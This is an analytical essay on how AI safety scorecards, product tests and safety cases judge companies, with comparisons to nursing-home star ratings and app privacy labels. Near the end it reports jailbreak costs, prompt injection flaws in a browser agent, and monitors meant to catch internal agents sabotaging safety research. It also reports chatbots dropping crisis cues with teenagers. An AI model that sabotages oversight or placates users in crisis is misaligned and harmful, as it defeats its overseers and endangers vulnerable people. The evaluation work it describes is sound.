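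*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers 16 companies that made eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each scored zero or one. They counted only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because "companies themselves control their scores" by deciding what to publish.

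OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%, and the average across all the companies scored was 53%. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% before discussing the rest. They call this substantial agreement, but two people randomly awarding points to about half the items would agree on 50%. They blame vague commitments and uneven documentation for many of the disagreements.

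The commitment to protect model weights has three indicators: security controls specific to the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access limited to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points, Amazon and Google each got one, and ten companies got none.

Palantir got all three without providing any evidence, because the researchers didn't consider it a developer of leading models and awarded the points by default. This seems to explain why the paper gives two averages for security, 23% with Palantir's points and 17% if Palantir gets zero. Meta got no points, although anyone could download Llama 3.3, the model on which the researchers assessed the company. Meta may have had unreleased models to protect, but a reader couldn't tell from its 0% and Palantir's 100% which company had better security.

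Default points also helped make watermarking the highest-scoring commitment, at 92%. The eight companies that made audio or visual models averaged 84%.

### Scale AI's point for a hazard benchmark

Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to other developers, scored 11 out of 30. It received four of those points by default for watermarking. It earned another point for advancing AI safety research, based on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark that measures hazardous knowledge in AI models.

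This award was correct by the study's criteria, because companies could earn the point by producing research or tools for safety evaluations, and other developers can use the benchmark. But the point does not measure the safety of Scale AI's own product. The researchers assessed the company on Donovan, a system for military and intelligence planning, and found no published safety evaluations of it. They also did not accept the benchmark as evidence that Scale AI had tested its own systems for the listed risks.

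The scorecard keeps the two questions separate but adds the answers together in its total. A point for giving other people a test counts as much as a point for having a programme to catch insiders who steal weights. Readers interested in Scale AI's safeguards would learn more from the separate indicators than from the total.

A company's score can depend heavily on how well its testing is documented. Salesforce reported two external red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because the researchers couldn't tell how structured they were. Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for taking part in a public challenge that someone else had organised. Their participation was easier to verify, but Salesforce may have learned more about its own products.

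The researchers also gave companies credit for constructive steps even if they contradicted them elsewhere. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the paper notes that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers call this the most defensible standard when the commitment is so vague, but they question whether such commitments mean much.

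### Security that companies have to keep private

A rule that counts only public evidence will miss some good security. Anthropic got no point for limiting access to its model weights, because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they covered the weights. It would be surprising if every employee could copy the weights, so Anthropic probably does limit access but didn't say so in the policy. OpenAI got the point for describing an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights.

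The researchers acknowledge that most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and that full openness about security could undermine it. They defend their rule by arguing that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that the companies had spoken in favour of public transparency. They also point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without becoming less secure.

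This argument is convincing for basic facts. An attacker gains little from learning that a company has an insider-threat programme, because most attackers would assume it has one. The argument is less convincing for the information a rater most needs, such as which attacks the programme would miss. A rule based on public evidence can therefore show whether a company is willing to say that a protection exists, but seldom how strong it is.

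SaferAI's replacement rule handles this better, at least in principle. A company could keep its security details private and still get full marks if independent experts verified them, for example through a confidential audit. But because SaferAI grades only frameworks, a company could also get full marks by committing to an audit that has not yet taken place.

A company can also look very different on the two scorecards. Amazon earned one of three security points in the White House study but received by far the best containment score from SaferAI. The two groups of researchers used different documents, and neither inspected Amazon's security.

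### Whether companies responded

Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will push companies to improve. xAI and Google DeepMind replaced their frameworks after SaferAI released scores in July 2025, and both weakened their commitments in several places. In August, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, writing instead that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's previous framework had listed the evidence it would use to check its safeguards after release, including misuse incidents and continued testing. The new one, published in September, mentioned only "post-market monitoring". These changes lowered both companies' marks. The researchers note that a company can improve its practices while publishing less about them, but neither company explained the changes clearly.

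Anthropic also weakened its ASL-3 security standard a week before releasing a model that required it. In February 2026 it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was a collective action problem, since the level of risk depends on every leading developer and Anthropic expected to fall behind if it slowed down alone. Stelling and colleagues, who had scored the earlier version, praised Anthropic for explaining the change.

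Some later changes went in the direction SaferAI wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU. The timing makes it hard to give the ratings much of the credit. The index also found that the new frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits, which are closer to proof than a longer description.

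Changes in the scores are hard to interpret because the criteria have also changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which applied SaferAI's criteria in the AI Safety Index, scored companies on whether they had defined danger thresholds for "most" risks, and three of them got 90%. Stelling and colleagues ask about "all" risks, and no company gets more than 50%. They say they keep their method fixed so that readers can track progress, but the change from "most" to "all" could have lowered a company's score on this item even if its policy stayed the same.

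There is even less evidence that practice changed. Anthropic credits its own framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and says some companies have since introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't mention ratings. Stelling and colleagues leave the relation between commitments and practice to future work, and no study appears to show that companies improved their safeguards in response to either scorecard.

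FAR.AI's jailbreak tests allow a rough comparison with the framework scores. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored 40% for deployment measures, while xAI's scored 19%. xAI also had the cheapest universal jailbreak of the four, but Google's framework scored the same as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models cost at least 45 times as much to break as Google's. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and some had changed their frameworks by the time of the tests. A better study would score the frameworks in force when each model was released, then test all the models with the same attacks.

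## Product ratings that record features and product ratings that test them

A parent choosing a chatbot needs to know how the product behaves, and its maker's safety framework won't show that. Some raters therefore assess products instead of companies. The AI Agent Index records what developers have published about their agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip, with little supervision. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, has testers use chatbots as a child or teenager might.

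### What the AI Agent Index records

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents and found that developers wrote plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covered fewer agents in more depth. It narrowed 95 candidates to 30 general-purpose agents that were available to the public by the end of 2025 and either attracted wide interest or came from a valuable or prominent developer. It recorded 45 fields for each agent, from price and legal ownership to approval steps, monitoring and safety tests.

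Seven of the researchers filled in the fields, each handling the same fields for every agent, and a second person reviewed each entry. They worked from public documents and sometimes opened an account to look at the interface, but they didn't test how any agent behaved. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they confirmed that a feature was absent.

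The researchers also sent each company its draft entries and gave it four weeks to correct them. Only 23% replied, and only 4 of 30 offered substantive comments. A correction process like this probably catches missed safeguards more often than overrated ones, because developers have little reason to correct errors in their favor.

| What the developer documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Some guardrail against harmful actions, or an option for customers to add one | 21 |
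| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions that users can see | 10 |
| A sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can change | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

About four times as many agents have a documented guardrail as have any published safety results. Even for the five agents with results, these totals don't show whether the developer tested the guardrails it describes.

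Users may also switch off a documented safeguard. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires approval before it edits files or runs commands, but a user can turn on a mode that approves these steps automatically. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but customers can set them to run in the background without it.

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. But its entry for internal safety tests contains only a reference to a section on misuse of agents in the underlying model's system card, without Anthropic's findings. Its entry for known incidents, another of the eight fields, mentions a cyber-espionage campaign. The agent Manus had information in just one safety field, which is probably the record of a problem, since Manus is among the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns. Staufer and colleagues use the count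 of filled fields to measure how much the public can find out, but it would make a poor safety score.

Staufer and colleagues see these gaps as a weaker form of safety-washing, in which developers publish general principles but selectively disclose the evidence others need to judge the risk. Documentation for half of the agents refers to a safety framework. The researchers also acknowledge that someone could quote their index selectively to make weak safeguards look adequate.

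### How Common Sense Media tests chatbots

Common Sense Media has assessed AI products since 2024, and in May 2026 it moved this work into a new Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the current method. Researchers first ask the company for information, then list the product's features and write a test plan. Where possible, they use accounts registered to children or teenagers, with the protections for that age turned on. They pose as different kinds of teenagers, "from curious to vulnerable to provocative", in single questions and long conversations. They often repeat a prompt because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

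The institute then rates the product on eight principles, such as keeping children safe, supporting human connection and using data responsibly. It also tests for "Red Lines", severe harms such as helping with suicide or disordered eating. For example, a product should currently detect at least 95% of clear statements that a child is in crisis. Ratings run from Minimal through Low, Moderate and High to Unacceptable.

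Researchers base the overall rating on the severity and likelihood of each harm rather than on an average, because good privacy shouldn't make up for a failure that could kill someone. A severe harm is rated High even if it is unlikely, and Unacceptable even if it is only infrequent. This is a sensible way to warn parents, but it gives companies little credit for partial progress. If a company made a severe failure much rarer, moving it from "expected" to "infrequent", its product would still be rated Unacceptable. The institute says its ratings reflect expert judgment and don't follow mechanically from a formula.

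The main ratings on the institute's website and in Common Sense Media's earlier reports are as follows.

| Product | Date | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Under 13 | September 2025 | High |
| Gemini with teen protections | September 2025 | High |
| Gemini K–12, for schools | January 2026 | High |
| Grok | January 2026 | Unacceptable |
| Claude | March 2026 | Moderate |
| AI features in Google Search | July 2026 | Unacceptable |
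| ChatGPT for Teens | October 2026 | Unacceptable |

Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* also lists a High rating for ChatGPT-5. Claude, which the institute describes as an assistant for adults, received the best rating in the table. A rater who gave credit for each protection aimed at young people would probably have placed the teenage version of Gemini above Claude.

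### Why Gemini's added protections didn't prevent a High rating

Google automatically gives users aged 13 to 17 a version of Gemini with extra content filters. According to Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025), several protections worked. Gemini consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play, told teenagers that it was a computer, not a friend, and wouldn't join in bullying. It got a Low risk rating for its use of data.

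The failures came mostly in long conversations about mental health. Testers tried 13 topics, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. Gemini responded well to short prompts that named the problem, but often missed symptoms that a teenager mentioned one at a time. In one conversation, a tester playing a teenager with psychosis said that their thoughts were being broadcast to other people. Gemini identified a possible delusion and recommended professional help, but when the tester replied that nothing was wrong, it apologised and dropped the subject. In another, it praised the "fantastic energy" of a user who had gone days without sleep.

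A filter that blocks forbidden subjects can't fix this, because none of the messages in such a conversation has to mention one. Common Sense Media concluded that Google had added filters to an adult product when it should have designed one for teenagers. It made the same criticism of Gemini Under 13. In January 2026, it found that the school version was the consumer product with features added to comply with school privacy laws. It again rated the product's use of data Low risk and the product overall High risk.

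According to Business Standard (2025), Google replied through the news site TechCrunch that it has specific policies for users under 18, tests its products by attacking them, and consults outside experts. It also said that some items in the report weren't available to accounts for minors. Another news summary, *Google Gemini Rated ‘High Risk’ for Kids and Teens*, adds that Google had no access to the prompts used in the tests. That complaint is reasonable, since a company can't easily check a failure it can't reproduce. But Google also said that it had added safeguards after Common Sense Media identified problem responses, so at least some of the failures were probably real. Google defended having a safety process, but the testers had mainly criticised the product that resulted from it.

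### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising stronger protections, including alerts to parents about dangerous conversations. The institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August. After the launch, its testers repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts for the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Unlike a single test, this comparison shows what changed for teenagers, although other updates in the same weeks could have contributed.

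ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But after the launch it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have, and it fell below the 95% threshold on three of the five Red Lines. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, came close to alleging safety-washing when he told Axios that the launch felt like a marketing announcement "not backed up with the engineering work".

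OpenAI disputed the findings, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). It said that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute suspected that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is, because its testers did get alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Both explanations fit the results, because the older accounts had a longer history and more time to link. A tester could distinguish between them by linking a new account, waiting two days, and then raising a sensitive subject. If OpenAI is right, the alert should arrive, although a parent who links an account during a crisis could still miss alerts in the first few hours.

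On crisis referrals, OpenAI cited its own larger-scale data, which showed that ChatGPT displayed hotline information to under-18 users more often over the period. This doesn't answer the criticism, because ChatGPT could show the hotline more often and still miss a quarter of the cases that call for it, particularly if more teenagers were raising such subjects.

Part of the dispute is about what a feature is for. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT starts new conversations in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave the mode by deleting a short prefix. The institute called this a failure. OpenAI said it had deliberately made Study Hours flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. A rater can report that teenagers can leave the mode in a few seconds, and parents can decide whether that is the control they wanted.

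### The likely errors of each method

The AI Agent Index can give credit to a safeguard that doesn't work. Perplexity, for example, had published research on defending agents against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page. Staufer and colleagues found no safety test results for Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, and security researchers had found several prompt injection weaknesses in it in 2025. The index can also miss a good safeguard that its developer never wrote about, or described only in a language other than English or Mandarin.

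Hands-on testers can mistake a chatbot's behaviour in a few conversations for its typical behaviour. Suppose a tester tries 40 separate crisis statements and requires a chatbot to detect 95% of them. A chatbot that detects 90% of such statements overall would pass about 22% of the time by luck, and one that detects 97% would fail about 12% of the time. With 400 statements, the 90% chatbot would almost never pass and the 97% chatbot would fail only about 1% of the time. The institute's total of more than 4,000 prompts is therefore good, but it had to divide them among many subjects and two periods. Repeating a prompt also adds less information than trying a new one.

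Testers also have to choose which teenagers to imitate. A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old may describe the same problem quite differently, and adults playing either may get the language wrong. Developers also change their products between tests, as Google did while SecureBio was testing Gemini, so a chatbot rating from the previous autumn may describe a version that is no longer available.

### What each rater could borrow

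Staufer and colleagues could test a few of the features they record. The documentation for Claude Code says that the agent can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. A tester could ask it to write somewhere else and check whether it does. For the 20 agents with a documented way to stop them, a tester could start a harmless task, press stop, and record how long the agent keeps going. These checks would take little effort and would show whether a described feature works, though not how well an agent resists a skilled attacker.

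The youth institute could record the same fields for every product, including the version tested and the number of attempts and failures for each advertised protection. It partly did this for ChatGPT for Teens by listing what OpenAI promised and then testing much of it. Its researchers already contact companies before publication and consider their factual corrections. A public correction form and dated entries, like those of the AI Agent Index, would let readers see what a company disputed and whether a later update fixed the problem.

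Testers could repeat automated tests whenever a product is updated. The institute's *AI products need a key benchmark* describes plans to automate its human tests with two technical organisations, Transluce and Humane Intelligence. The institute also plans to publish tests that developers can run themselves. These would help honest developers find faults but would also let others tune a product to the test. Keeping some test conversations private would reduce that risk, but companies would then have the same difficulty as Google in checking the results.

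### Raters funded by the companies they rate

Staufer and colleagues report that MATS, a research training programme, paid stipends to two of them. They name no AI company as a funder.

The youth institute takes money from companies whose products it tests. When it launched the institute, Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as industry-related funders, alongside philanthropists. A CNN report carried by KRDO put the starting budget at $20 million a year. The institute's *We're crash-testing AI* states that "some of our funders make AI products that we test". Neither the launch announcement nor the list of funders shows how much each funder gave.

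The institute says that it alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and has complete editorial independence. According to Common Sense Media, funders have no say in the institute's operation or research. Current employees and affiliates of funders can't sit on its advisory board. Companies see the findings before publication but can't approve or edit them. These protections are useful, although outsiders have to take most of them on trust. The announcement also doesn't cover what would happen to the budget if a funder withdrew after a bad rating.

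Besides this funding, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a partnership on AI guidelines and education in January 2024 (THE Journal, *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*, 2024). In January 2026, they merged their competing California ballot proposals on children's safety into one.

None of this shows that the ratings are biased. Claude, made by a funder, has the best rating in the table, but Common Sense Media published it before the institute's launch. ChatGPT for Teens got the worst possible rating five months after the OpenAI Foundation appeared on the list of funders. Seven ratings are too few to reveal a modest bias in either direction. Giving outside experts the test conversations with the product names removed, and comparing their judgments with the published ratings, would be a better check.

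OpenAI has also cited this support when asked about its own safety plans. In its survey for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a plan to keep highly advanced AI controllable, safe and beneficial. In its answer, OpenAI mentioned its foundation's support for independent testing and stronger industry standards, and linked to the youth institute's launch. A reviewer could fairly give credit for helping to pay for outside tests, but credit for OpenAI's own safeguards should depend on how they perform in those tests.

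## Self-declared features in nursing-home and app-privacy ratings

AI safety ratings are only a few years old, and few of the claims they reward have been checked afterward. Nursing-home ratings and app privacy labels have a longer record. The US government's star ratings for nursing homes used to depend heavily on the homes' own reports, and app developers write the privacy labels that Apple and Google display. Researchers compared both with better evidence and found many errors. The government has since replaced one set of self-reports with payroll records, but the app stores still rely largely on what developers report.

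### How a three-star home could get five stars

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, gives each nursing home one to five stars. Homes have good reason to care about their rating. Brookings (2016), a Washington research institute, cites a study that found that after CMS released the ratings, the market share of one-star homes fell by 8% and the share of five-star homes rose by more than 6%.

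CMS starts with on-site inspections by independent inspectors. It grades the results against other homes in the same state, and only the top 10% get five stars. It then adjusts this rating for staffing and for quality measures, such as how many residents have pressure ulcers. Before 2018, homes reported their own data on both. A high score on either could add a star, and a very low score could remove one. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, by Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, points out that an average home with three stars from its inspection could reach five through its own reports.

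*Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) studied 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013 to find out whether they were exaggerating. The researchers compared the ratings with financial data the homes had filed with a state office and with residents' complaints to the state health department. They built a model from homes that showed no sign of inflation, then used it to predict the highest rating each of the other homes could have earned. They counted any home above its predicted maximum as a likely inflator (NIHCM, *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings*, 2017). Between 6% and 8.5% of the homes fell into this group, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *In reality, many of them are not really providing five-star services*.

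Nobody caught these homes falsifying anything, and the model could wrongly flag an unusually good home. It would also miss one that exaggerated but stayed below its predicted maximum. Complaints provide some separate support. McKnight's, a trade publication on long-term care, reports that homes with the same inspection rating had similar numbers of complaints, while the numbers differed significantly among homes with the same overall rating. We would expect this if the self-reported stars were a poor guide to care, but complaints can also prompt inspections, so complaints and inspection ratings aren't fully independent.

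### Payroll records and the homes that lost stars

The 2010 Affordable Care Act required nursing homes to submit staffing data from payroll and other records that the government could audit. CMS began collecting the data in 2016 and started using them in the star ratings in April 2018. Under a CMS memo (2018), a home that missed the deadline, or whose audit found significant inaccuracies, would get a one-star staffing rating and lose one overall star for a quarter. A home therefore couldn't protect its rating by staying silent, as some firms do in Lyon and Maxwell's model of environmental disclosure. CMS also gave a one-star staffing rating to any home that reported seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse.

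In July 2018, 1,387 of 15,616 homes, or nearly 9%, had the lowest staffing rating, according to a Kaiser Health News analysis that McKnight's reported. Some had too many days without a nurse, some had sent data that CMS couldn't verify, and others had sent nothing, so the 9% is not an estimate of how many homes had lied. According to Pulse Nigeria's *Medicare slashes star ratings for staffing at 1 in 11 nursing homes*, a republished news report, the change lowered the overall rating of roughly half of these homes, and 79 still had five stars overall.

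CMS tightened the rule in 2019, lowering the limit from seven days to four. KFF Health News counted 1,638 demoted homes, of which 500 still had an overall rating of three stars or more. *Nursing Homes' Star Ratings Significantly Impacted by New CMS Updates*, from the accounting firm CLA, reports that 5,066 homes lost at least one staffing star. The four-day rule can't explain all of these losses, because it sends a home straight to one star and 1,597 of the homes went from three stars to two. CMS had also changed the scoring. The homes' trade group complained that many would lose stars overnight although "nothing changed in staffing levels and in quality of care". The group was right that a lower rating didn't mean care had worsened since the month before. It also warned that payroll records could understate staffing if managers left out some hours by mistake.

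Some homes may also have adapted to the rule. After CMS announced the penalty for days without a registered nurse, 27% fewer homes reported such days, according to the health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, while 7% more reported days with some nurse time but less than the required eight hours. The inspector general saw an overall improvement. But a home could avoid the penalty by bringing in a nurse just long enough to report more than zero hours, much as an AI company could build a weak filter and truthfully announce that it has one.

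Payroll data also revealed staffing patterns that the old reports had not. VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) describes research that found large daily swings, low weekend staffing, and levels often well below what CMS expected. But the reform didn't cover most quality measures. In McKnight's' *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, the researcher David Grabowski warned that CMS rarely audited homes' figures on pressure ulcers or pain, which left them open to the same bias as the old staffing reports.

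### What researchers found behind privacy labels

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. A label lists the kinds of data an app collects, such as location or contacts, and Apple's labels also give the purpose. Developers fill in the labels, and Apple states that it hasn't verified them. Google's store already listed each app's permissions, generated automatically from the app's files. Google removed that list after introducing the self-declared labels, then restored it when developers objected.

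Some researchers checked the labels by running the apps. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, put recognisable data, such as an invented device name, on an iPhone. They left each app open for one minute without touching it and searched the outgoing traffic for that data. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, used a program that tapped through each app for three minutes, and they also inferred what the app's maker used the data for. Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024), in *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, ran Android apps for five minutes and recorded which personal data the apps read and which they sent.

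Other studies used language models to compare labels with the apps' privacy policies, the longer legal documents that developers must also provide. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2023) did this for Apple's store. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) and *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) did it for Google's.

| Study | Apps | Compared with | Mismatches |
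|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | 1,687 (Apple) | Traffic from an untouched app | At least 276 apps (16%) sent undeclared data |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 (Apple) | Traffic and inferred purpose | 3,423 apps (67%) left out data or misstated a purpose |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | 3,953 (Google, September 2023) | Data read or sent | 81% of apps read or sent undeclared data |
| Ali and colleagues | 474,669 (Apple) | Privacy policy | 97% of apps labelled "Data Not Collected" had a policy indicating otherwise |
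| Silva and colleagues | 7,770 games and 1,711 other apps (Google) | Privacy policy | 53% of the games and 61% of the others |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 (Google) | Privacy policy | Over 90% of apps had at least one; about a third of all disclosures disagreed |

The rates range from 16% to over 90% largely because the researchers counted different things. The 16% figure is a minimum, since many apps send more data once someone uses them. It also includes 641 apps that had no label to violate, and excluding them raises the rate to over a quarter. However, the undeclared data was often just the phone's operating system version.

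Xiao and colleagues deliberately picked apps that used sensitive functions of the phone or whose labels and policies disagreed, so the 67% is not an estimate for Apple's whole store. When they checked their method by hand on a separate set of apps, about 89% of the mismatches it reported were real, but it found only about 61% of the mismatches that people found.

Arkalakis and colleagues counted an app if it read undeclared data, even if the data never left the phone. Google doesn't require developers to declare data that stays on the phone, so an app could follow the rules exactly and still be among the 81%. The researchers chose this standard because they regard Google's exemptions as loopholes. When they counted only data that apps sent out, they still found undeclared sharing in 44%, and their method would have missed data that an app had encrypted or heavily disguised.

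Comparing an app's privacy label with its privacy policy can't show what the app does. Ali and colleagues found that about 65% of the apps they checked may have used a template for their policy, and a template can mention data that the app never collects. But the label often seems less complete than the policy. Silva and colleagues examined the code of games and found that policies covered 66.8% of the sensitive data the code might request, while labels covered only 36.4%.

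The "over 90%" figure is the hardest to interpret. Khatun and Bello compared 14 categories of data for collection and again for sharing, so each app had 28 possible mismatches. If a language model misread one comparison in twenty, about 76% of correctly labelled apps would appear to have at least one mismatch. The share of individual disclosures that disagreed, about a third, is more informative. AI raters face the same choice between reporting that a company failed on something and reporting how often it failed.

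### Lies, mistakes and old labels

A mismatch doesn't show why the label is wrong. Researchers wrote to Android developers about odd labels and received 889 replies, and *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) reports general confusion about how to fill in Google's form. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) describes one developer who left the form unfinished because of a single unticked box, and others who added features to their apps and forgot to update labels that may have been accurate when written.

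Developers also include other companies' code in their apps, for advertising or measuring use, and may not know what data it collects. Some suppliers of this code publish guides to filling in the label. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 of these guides against the suppliers' actual traffic and found 14 incomplete, wrong or vague. Flurry collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare location, so a developer who followed it would have published a false label.

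Other cases look less innocent. Xiao and colleagues found 347 apps that declared data as necessary for the app to work but used it for advertising, a use that people tend to accept less readily. Another 169 apps passed sensitive data through the phone's web browser, where Apple's rules arguably don't require a label. One, a Brazilian bank's app, opened a web page with the user's exact coordinates in the URL. This may have been a way around the rules or careless design.

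Arkalakis and colleagues traced 59% of the discrepancies in data collection to outside code and 41% to the developers' own code, but said they could neither prove nor rule out bad intent. They also tested 99 apps made by Google, which wrote the form. By their strict standard, Google had filled in the form incompletely for 47 of these apps, and none of the discrepancies came from outside code.

### What Apple and Google changed

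Apple and Google now give developers more help with outside code. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) refers to Apple's privacy manifests and Google's SDK Index. A manifest is a file in which the maker of an app or code library lists the data it collects, and the Index is a public catalogue of such libraries. These should reduce honest mistakes, but manifests are also self-declared, so a supplier that wrote a bad guide can get its manifest wrong too.

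Google also lets developers show that an outside organisation has reviewed their app's security. In September 2023, Arkalakis and colleagues found undeclared data in 9 of the 27 apps they tested with this mark. Google warns that the review may not verify the label, but a user who sees both on the same page could easily assume it does.

Few apps improved on their own. Between March and June 2023, 81 of the apps that Arkalakis and colleagues were following corrected their discrepancies, while 72 that previously had none developed them. Khatun and Bello, who collected their data in 2025, report that nobody systematically checks Google's labels against policies or app behaviour at scale. The time required is a poor reason not to run at least a simple check. At one minute per app, Koch and colleagues needed about 28 hours of running time on a single iPhone.

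### Which of these checks would work for AI safeguards

Three things made it possible to check nursing homes and apps, and AI raters have only some of them.

| Basis for a check | Nursing homes | App labels | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept for another purpose | Payroll, financial reports, complaints | Permission lists | Training and access logs, which companies hold privately |
| Behaviour visible from outside | Partly, through inspections | Yes, in network traffic | Yes for refusals and filters, no for training or the security of weights |
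| Power to demand data | CMS, by law | Apple and Google, as a condition of sale | None for private raters, some for regulators |

Payroll records are useful because a home keeps them to pay its staff, who will notice if their hours are wrong. AI companies have comparable records. OpenAI relied on them when it searched its old training runs. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so its accounts should show how many it has bought. But outsiders can't see these records unless the company agrees.

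A rater can test refusals and filters by using the product, much as researchers tested apps. But while an app that leaks a user's location will often do so for anyone who opens it, a weak filter may seem to work perfectly until a skilled attacker tries to bypass it.

The largest difference between CMS and AI safety raters is the power to demand data. CMS could treat a missing report as a sign of low staffing because the law required homes to report. The Future of Life Institute can only ask companies for information, and some don't answer. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models, but that doesn't give private raters access to them. The power to demand data isn't enough on its own, since Apple and Google could have demanded accurate privacy labels from the start.

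Even with full access, AI raters would have a harder job than nursing-home or app-privacy raters. An hour of a nurse's time means much the same in every home, and a phone either sends its location or doesn't, even if people disagree about which cases a label should cover. A safeguard's strength has no standard unit because it depends on who attacks it. Payroll records show that a nurse was in the building, but not how well the nurse looked after anyone. Similarly, a company's logs could show which products run a misuse filter and how often it blocks a request. Logs could establish where xAI's filters operate, for example, but a rater would still need skilled attackers to find out what gets past them.

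## Safety cases and graded audits as evidence for credit

Private raters can't demand an AI company's logs, so they depend on what the company offers. They can still decide beforehand what evidence deserves credit. One proposal is to ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Another is to give every audit an assurance level, a rating of how much confidence it supports, based on the audit's depth and the auditor's access and independence. Safety cases and graded audits take far more work than completing a checklist, but they can still mislead.

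### What a safety case adds to a test result

Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making (Feakins, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objective, scope, evidence and argument. The objective is what must be true for the system to be safe enough, and the scope is the setting in which the case holds. For a misuse filter, the evidence might be that hired attackers needed 40 hours to beat it. The argument would explain why 40 hours is enough, perhaps because the company bans nearly all attackers within their first ten hours.

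Companies often publish evidence without much of an argument. xAI's low answer rates for Grok 4, for example, were reassuring only if its test requests resembled those a dangerous user would send. In a safety case, xAI would have had to state that assumption explicitly, and readers could have asked for evidence of it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) begins with the broad claim that a model with safeguards doesn't raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a set threshold. The developer then breaks this into smaller, testable claims. One assumption is that the developer can notice a growing risk and change its safeguards within a month, before the risk crosses the threshold. The one-month figure is an arbitrary placeholder, and a real developer would have to justify its own. Survey questions about filters rarely cover this response time, although a filter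 protects people poorly if the company takes months to repair it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* takes a similar approach, with five principles that form a step-by-step plan. The institute argues that clear problem statements and evaluations have driven progress elsewhere in machine learning and could do the same for safeguards. For a rater, this means a company should write down what a safeguard has to achieve before anyone tests it. Otherwise the company can look at the result and then decide it was good enough.

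In 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* said that a comprehensive case, covering every risk over a system's whole life, did not seem feasible, and offered a narrower template for cyberattacks. Raters can work with narrow cases because, to give credit for one feature, they need a case for that feature only.

### "All internal model activity is monitored"

AI developers use agents for much of their own work, including safety research and training new models, and they worry that an agent with unintended aims could sabotage it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual protection. A second AI model, the monitor, reads records of what the agents did and flags anything suspicious for people to review. The monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted. To measure how well it works, companies plant synthetic attacks, which are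 made-up records of the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, and count how many the monitor flags.

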